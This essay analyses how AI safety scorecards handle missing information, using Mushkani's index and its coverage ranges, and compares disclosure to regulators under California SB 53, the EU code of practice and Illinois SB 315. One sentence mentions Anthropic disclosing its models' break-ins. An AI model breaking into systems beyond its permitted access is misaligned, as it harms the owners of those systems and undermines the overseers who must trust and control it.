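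Under the zero-credit rule, a company gains nothing by hiding a gap, but it can cheat by publishing documents about practices that don't exist. B could go from 30% to 100% by writing seven policies it doesn't intend to follow. Mushkani requires dates, recorded decisions and outcomes, which makes such documents more work to produce. He also gives full marks for accessibility claims only after independent verification, so unverified ones earn half at most.

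When A hides its gaps, its lower bound stays the same, but its upper bound rises to 100%. The midpoint of the range, which always equals the half-credit score, also rises. Mushkani mistakenly calls the known-only score the midpoint, but B's known-only score is at the top of its range.

A rater could remove most of the temptation by not publishing a known-only score when coverage is below a minimum. If the minimum were 70%, B would have no known-only score, and A would lose its known-only score if it deleted the two pages, because its coverage would fall to 60%.

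Mushkani also tries to make developers less reluctant to publish bad news. He deducts no marks for incidents that a developer discloses, and gives credit if the developer also explains what happened. Under this rule, Anthropic would have lost no marks for disclosing its models' break-ins, and would have earned credit for a good enough account of them.

### The pilot scores

Mushkani's raters collected evidence from May to September 2025. OpenAI scored highest, at 0.32 out of 1, and had the highest coverage, about 40%. Anthropic followed with a score of 0.20 and coverage of about 28%. Google DeepMind, Mistral and Stability AI scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and six others scored near 0.14. The lowest coverage was roughly 15% and the median was near 18%, so the raters had no information on about four in five indicators for a typical developer.

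The paper labels these as known-only scores and doesn't print the bounds for any company, although its stated convention is to publish all three together. Multiplying each score by the coverage gives an estimate of the bounds, if coverage is the same in all four pillars.

| Developer | Published score | Coverage | Estimated lower bound | Estimated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.32 | about 40% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
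| Anthropic | 0.20 | about 28% | 0.06 | 0.78 |

Anthropic has the lower score but the higher upper bound, only because the raters found less information about it, so a higher upper bound isn't a sign of better practices. If a developer's coverage is higher in the pillars where it does well, as seems likely for developers that earn most of their credit from transparency, both of its bounds would be somewhat higher, but the range would be just as wide.

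The ranges can't be used to rank any two developers. Coverage never exceeds about 40%, so no lower bound can be above about 0.40 and no upper bound can be below about 0.60. Every developer's range therefore includes everything between those two values, whatever marks the raters gave. The gap of about 0.02 between Mistral and Meta means very little when each developer's range is probably about 0.80 wide.

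There is also some reason to doubt that the published scores are known-only scores. Companies mostly publish good news, so known-only scores should be high, as they would have been for weight security in the White House study. A known-only score of 0.32 would mean that OpenAI did badly on most of the indicators it had published something about. The scores also follow coverage closely, as lower bounds would, because a lower bound can never exceed coverage and is just below it when the evidence is mostly favourable. If the published figures are lower bounds, OpenAI's range is 0.32 to 0.92 and its known-only score is roughly 0.80, while Anthropic's range is 0.20 to 0.92 and its known-only score is roughly 0.71.

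The method could also have pushed the scores down. The known-only formula divides by the number of indicators with evidence, so it doesn't work for a pillar with none, and Mushkani doesn't explain how he scores such a pillar. With 18% coverage, some pillars are probably empty. If he counts an empty pillar as zero, a developer with 60% on one pillar and no evidence on the other three scores 15% overall, about the same as most of the pilot developers.

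The other feature is the grading scale. The 2025 version treats a blank as unknown on yes-or-no indicators, but on graded ones it gives 0 when there is "no verifiable artifact", and a 0 counts as known. Suppose four of company B's seven blanks were on graded indicators. Its known-only score would fall from 100% to 43%, its coverage would rise from 30% to 70%, and its range would shrink from 30–100% to 30–60%. Readers would think the raters knew a good deal about B, although the raters had found nothing new. The low coverage in the pilot suggests the raters didn't apply the scale this way throughout. But a rating that distinguishes "unknown" from "no" has to do so on every indicator, or its ranges will be too narrow.

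### Which score to use

Mushkani recommends using the lower bound for purchasing and for safety-critical uses. He advises buyers to set minimums for the overall score, each pillar and coverage, and to check that the supplier publishes a process for reporting and fixing security flaws, a complaints channel with response times, and a current model card. He also advises them to treat the index as a checklist and to ask suppliers for the original documents behind their scores.

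This brings back the zero-credit rule, but in a setting where it does less harm. A buyer who sees a blank can ask the supplier about it before signing, and the supplier could lose the contract by not answering. If the supplier still won't answer, the buyer can usually choose another. Rejecting a careful but secretive supplier is a less serious mistake for the buyer than trusting a careless one with something dangerous.

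The minimum for coverage also gives companies a reason to admit that they lack a practice, which the zero-credit rule doesn't. Suppose a company has four of ten practices and has published only those, so its lower bound and its coverage are both 40%. If the buyer requires 70% coverage, the company must disclose something about three more indicators, and it can do so by admitting that it lacks those practices.

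For research and for tracking developers over time, Mushkani recommends reporting the known-only score with the full range and the coverage of each pillar. The known-only score is a poor choice for tracking. Suppose company B publishes evidence on four more indicators next year and turns out to meet two of them. Its known-only score falls from 100% to 71%, although it has become more open and may not have changed its practices. Its range narrows from 30–100% to 50–80%, which reflects the change much better. Researchers who follow all of Mushkani's advice would see the narrower range as well as the lower score, but a chart of known-only scores alone would show a decline.

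He suggests that regulators direct their audits at developers with low scores and low coverage. This seems the best use of coverage, because it treats missing information as a reason to investigate rather than as a finding.

Mushkani acknowledges that the index may undercount practices that developers keep private, and that developers may publish documents without doing what they describe. The range accounts for the first problem but not the second. If a company's documents are false, its real score can be below the reported lower bound, which is therefore not a true lower bound. The range also doesn't account for ordinary disagreements between raters about what a document shows.

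Mushkani also warns that the evidence favours developers who write in English. An unknown for Alibaba Cloud may therefore mean that the raters missed a disclosure, not that the company made none, and he plans searches in more languages. The index leaves out many small community projects that let people shape AI, because they are often experimental or no longer active, so it gives too much weight to well-funded developers. He calls the early results a baseline and not a definitive ranking, and the ranges are too wide to support one.

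### Other AI ratings that mark unknowns

Known-only scoring also appears in an index that compares how much AI threatens democracy across countries. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, a post by the index's creators on the forum LessWrong, explains that an indicator counts towards a country's score only if data for that country exist. The creators chose not to penalise countries for gaps because the data were limited, and they connect this choice to a limitation of their method. The choice is easier to defend for countries than for companies, because a gap often means that nobody collected the figures. But a government can also withhold them, and the governments most likely to do so may be those of greatest concern.

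Some company ratings keep the score but add a warning when the evidence is weak. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which rates how much companies could gain or lose from AI, sorts its evidence into four tiers, from audited figures down to analysts' estimates. It flags a score as "Limited Confidence" if more than half of the inputs come from the two weakest tiers. If Mushkani flagged every developer with more than half of its indicators unknown, he would flag all the developers in his pilot.

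*AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), a method for rating software companies, goes further and rates confidence separately. Raters judge the evidence for each score on five properties, giving each property 0, 0.5 or 1. When several independent assessments are available, the confidence rating is limited by either the quality of the evidence or the agreement between the assessments, whichever is weaker. This rule would be useful for safety scorecards, which may agree about a company that discloses nothing only because they are all missing the same documents.

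*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest labels of any AI rating but gives no scores. It documents 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and records 45 facts about each in short notes. "None found" means the researchers found no public information, "None" means they confirmed the feature was absent, and "Not applicable" means the question didn't fit. The White House study gave a zero in the first two cases and full marks in the third.

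The researchers left 227 of the 1,350 entries blank because they found no information. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) were blank, compared with about 8% of the rest. The blank share of safety entries was highest for business products, at 66%, and lowest for chat products, at 44%. Anthropic's Claude Code had information for all eight safety entries, while the agents of Moonshot AI and Manus had it for only one each.

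Some blanks are hard to interpret even when they are carefully labeled. Staufer and colleagues recorded facts about each agent but not about the model inside it, and most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An agent with no safety results of its own may use a model that the model's developer tested thoroughly. That testing doesn't show that the agent is safe, since the tools and permissions added to a model create new risks, but the agent is still in a different position from one that uses an untested model.

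Researchers can also drop the labels when they summarise their findings. Staufer and colleagues found a safety framework for only one of five agents from Chinese companies, and so write that these agents "typically lack" them. In the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, they add that the companies' compliance "may simply not be publicly documented". A reader who sees only the first statement would mistake "None found" for "None".

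The team gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and the developers of only four of the 30 agents made substantive comments. Companies in Stanford's 2025 index revised many of their answers at the same stage. The comparison is rough, because many of those companies had already agreed to take part. But they also had more at stake. Stanford's team was about to publish a score and a rank, while a developer that ignored Staufer and colleagues risked only a "None found" entry in a table.

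## Disclosure to regulators and auditors instead of the public

A "None found" entry means that the researchers found no evidence of a practice, though a regulator or auditor may have seen a great deal. New rules in California, the European Union and Illinois create ways for the largest AI developers to share safety information without publishing it. The rules differ in who sees the unpublished material and in how much the public learns afterwards. Both differences matter to raters, who can't give credit for a check that leaves no public trace.

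### California: redactions that readers can see

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

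A large developer must publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon.

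The company may remove passages from these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. By contrast, when xAI deleted the paragraph about the UK AI Security Institute from Grok 4's model card, readers of the new version could not tell that anything was missing.

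The redaction clause doesn't require companies to send the full text to the state, so normally nobody outside the company checks the redacted parts. The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large AI developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so they may give the state evidence about internal models that the AI Safety Index's staff could not get.

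An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

### The European Union: full reports for the regulator

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter for the European Commission. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's web version of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs write that they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and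 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026.

A company that signs the safety chapter gives its framework, unredacted, to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. By the time it releases a model, it also hands over a report that it may redact only if national security law requires it. The report has to contain:

- all evaluation results that help to explain the model's systemic risks, with a description of how the company ran and scored each test;
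- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop, every security measure it uses, and how those measures meet the goal;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

The samples would help show whether a company ran its tests properly, a question Marks raised about Grok 4. The deadline is also much tighter than common practice. Google published full results for Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 days after release. A signatory can delay its report to the AI Office by at most 15 business days, and only if it sends an interim version and the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith.

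The security duties don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The White House study had no such exemption for companies like Meta.

The public gets much less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive details. Under a separate chapter, companies must give the AI Office general documentation about a model on request, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the chapter only recommends publishing this documentation. A company could therefore follow the whole code and still get zeros on many scorecard indicators.

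The code binds companies and doesn't require the AI Office to publish its view of a report. Raters could credit a company for filing one, as the White House study credited OpenAI and Anthropic for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. But filing a report doesn't show that a company's practices passed a check, and the Office may not have the staff to study every report closely. In their statement, the chairs called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and worried that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments.

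### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law copies much of California's, including the revenue threshold and redaction rules. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the significant addition. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, so no company has yet been audited under it.

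The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. But the company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, to take no notes, or to sign a confidentiality agreement. The lead auditor signs the report, which must cover whether the company has substantially complied with the law, any material deviations and the reasons for them, the company's internal controls, and how the audit was done.

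The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to hire an auditor, and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden.

A clean audit report gives a rater limited evidence because the state, like the public, receives only the redacted copy. If the state asks for access to the report, the company can still redact it. The law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one. In most cases, though, the auditor will be the only outsider who has seen everything.

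The auditor mainly checks whether the company follows its own framework. The law requires the framework to describe how the company secures its weights but sets no minimum level of security, so a vaguer framework is easier to pass. An auditor could truthfully report that Amazon, with its detailed security plans, and xAI, with its one-line assurance, had both done what they wrote.

| | California SB 53 | EU safety chapter | Illinois SB 315 |
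|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Framework and risk summaries, with marked redactions | Summaries, where necessary | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| What officials see | Also summaries on internal use, and incident reports | Full framework and model reports | As in California, plus the redacted audit report |
| Who outside the company routinely sees the full text | Nobody | AI Office | Auditor |
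| Status in October 2026 | In force | In use, voluntary | Signed, with audits from 2028 |

### What an auditor would see

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding audit than the Illinois law requires. They argue that outsiders can't judge AI companies from public documents alone, since many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Their auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice, so a company couldn't pass by promising very little.

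Depending on the audit, the auditors would interview staff and see the inside of the models, governance documents, and records of training and of how the company allocates computing power. A few of them might work on site under a strict confidentiality agreement to review the most sensitive material. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. The public would get a summary or redacted version that still sets out the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

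It would also state how much confidence the audit supports, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditors rely on | How feasible it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| 2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
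| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet possible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet possible |

For weight security, a level 1 auditor might read the company's access policy, while a level 2 auditor might also interview engineers and check the access records. Neither could be sure that the company hadn't staged the evidence to mislead them. A scorecard that marks a practice as verified should therefore show the audit level next to it.

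Rishi Bommasani of the Stanford transparency index and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote the proposal. Several of their co-authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain if audits became standard. The argument could still be right, but their possible gain is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere that such audits work.

### One company's weight security, scored three ways

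Suppose a scorecard has 30 indicators, including the White House study's three on weight security. Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have each earned 15 points on the other 27. Each has published a framework with the passage on weight security blacked out and a note that publishing the passage would weaken its cybersecurity.

Alder has security controls for its weights and limits access to them, but it has no programme to detect insider threats. An auditor has checked this, and Alder has published the auditor's summary. Birch has none of the three practices, and nobody has audited it.

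| Treatment | Alder's weight security | Alder's total | Birch's weight security | Birch's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies really do | 2 of 3 | 57% | 0 of 3 | 50% |
| Zero credit | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Half credit for a justified redaction | 1.5 | 55% | 1.5 | 55% |
| "Verified in private" mark | 2 | 57% | 0 | 50% |

The zero-credit rule scores Birch correctly but Alder incorrectly. Half credit scores both incorrectly, and it gives Birch five percentage points for hiding that it has no defences. If Birch's note implied defences that don't exist, it could break the law against misleading statements, but the law could be enforced only if someone discovered this.

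Readers can infer from a redaction, but not from silence, that the company claims to have something to protect. The rater still doesn't know whether the practice exists, so the fairest treatment is to mark the three indicators as unknown and report a range, which would be 50–60% for Birch.

The "verified in private" mark is accurate for both companies in this example. But if the scorecard shows a mark for each indicator, a thief can see that an audited company lacks a programme to detect insiders. The rater could reduce this risk by publishing only the group total, so readers would learn that Alder has two of the three practices but not which two. The rater could also give Alder a few months to fix the gap before publishing the result.

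The mark should appear with who did the check and when, what it covered, the assurance level, and who paid. It should also expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A scorecard could treat a lapsed mark as unknown until the next audit.

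### Objections to private checks

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. Suppose that half of all companies have a practice and that auditors correctly pass 95% of those that do. If auditors wrongly pass 10% of the companies without it, a company that passes has about a 90% chance of having the practice. If they wrongly pass 50%, the chance falls to about 66%. A lenient auditor's pass is still some evidence, but giving it a full point would be too generous.

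The Illinois law bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and could hire a different one the next year. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs, and research into other ways of paying auditors. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. Until such a body exists, raters could record how often each auditor reports a failure, since an auditor who has never found a material deviation at any company deserves less trust.

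The public also can't repeat a private check, whereas anyone can open a link to a published policy. This loss weakens one of the best arguments for the zero-credit rule. But opening a link confirms only that the company wrote something. An auditor who has looked at access records knows more about who can copy the weights than any reader of the policy. Illinois also gives outsiders some indirect checks, because the report must name the people involved and describe their method, and the law protects employees responsible for safety who report violations.

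A third worry is that small firms may not be able to afford an audit. The Illinois duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and the EU code lets smaller signatories give less detail, but these exemptions don't protect small firms' scores. If a scorecard gives full marks only for audited practices, a startup with good but unaudited defences will score lower than a large rival whose identical defences were audited. This is still documentation bias, with a more expensive form of documentation. A rater could accept a narrower and cheaper check, such as one covering only the three indicators on weight security. Raters could also mark the practice as unknown, instead of absent, for companies below the legal threshold.

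Some ratings, including the AI Pluralism Index and the White House study, exclude all confidential evidence, with good reason. A rater who relies on private conversations can't show readers why it gave a score, and a company might persuade the rater to give it a better score.

A rater can give the "verified in private" mark without seeing anything confidential. The rater needs only the auditor's published conclusion, which is a dated public document. Under the Illinois law, it will be on the company's own website, so it might satisfy even the White House study's rule. The harder decision is whether to accept the conclusion without the evidence behind it. Sustainability raters face a similar choice when they use audited accounts, but they can rely on a long-established profession with its own regulators. AI auditing doesn't have such a profession or regulators yet, so for now a cautious rater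 might give less than a full point.

### What silence means when publication is compulsory

When disclosure is voluntary, a company may say nothing about its weight security because it sees no benefit in disclosing it. California law now requires large developers to address the subject in their frameworks. If a company's framework omits weight security without marking a redaction, either the law doesn't apply to the company or the company has broken the law.

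The odds formula from disclosure theory shows how much this could change. In the earlier example, 70% of companies had a practice but only one in ten of them published it, so a silent company had a 68% chance of having it. Now suppose a law makes 99% of the companies with the practice describe it, and 80% of those without it admit the gap or describe something weaker. The chance that a silent company has the practice falls to about 10%, so the zero-credit rule would be right about roughly 90% of silent companies, up from 32%. These figures are invented, and the improvement depends on companies with good practices being much more willing to obey the law than companies without them.

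The penalties may be too small to make every developer comply. A first fine of $1 million under the Illinois law is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it covers. A developer that values its security details at more than the fine could accept it, though legally redacting them would be simpler.

Compulsory publication also makes some indicators less useful. Once every large developer has to publish a framework, they will all get full marks for having one, and raters will have to compare what the frameworks contain, as SaferAI does. Scores will depend partly on whether a law applies, so a scorecard should record which companies each law covers. Otherwise a blank from a developer below the revenue threshold will look the same as a blank from one that has broken the law.

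A company's public silence about safety incidents will remain hard to interpret even if every company obeys the reporting laws. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days in California and, once the law takes effect, within 72 hours in Illinois. Both states exempt these reports from public records requests. California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, and Illinois will do the same from 2029, so raters won't learn from them which companies had incidents.

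Both laws also define incidents narrowly. They count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to report a theft that had not yet harmed anyone. A regulator that has received no reports therefore can't conclude that the weights are safe.
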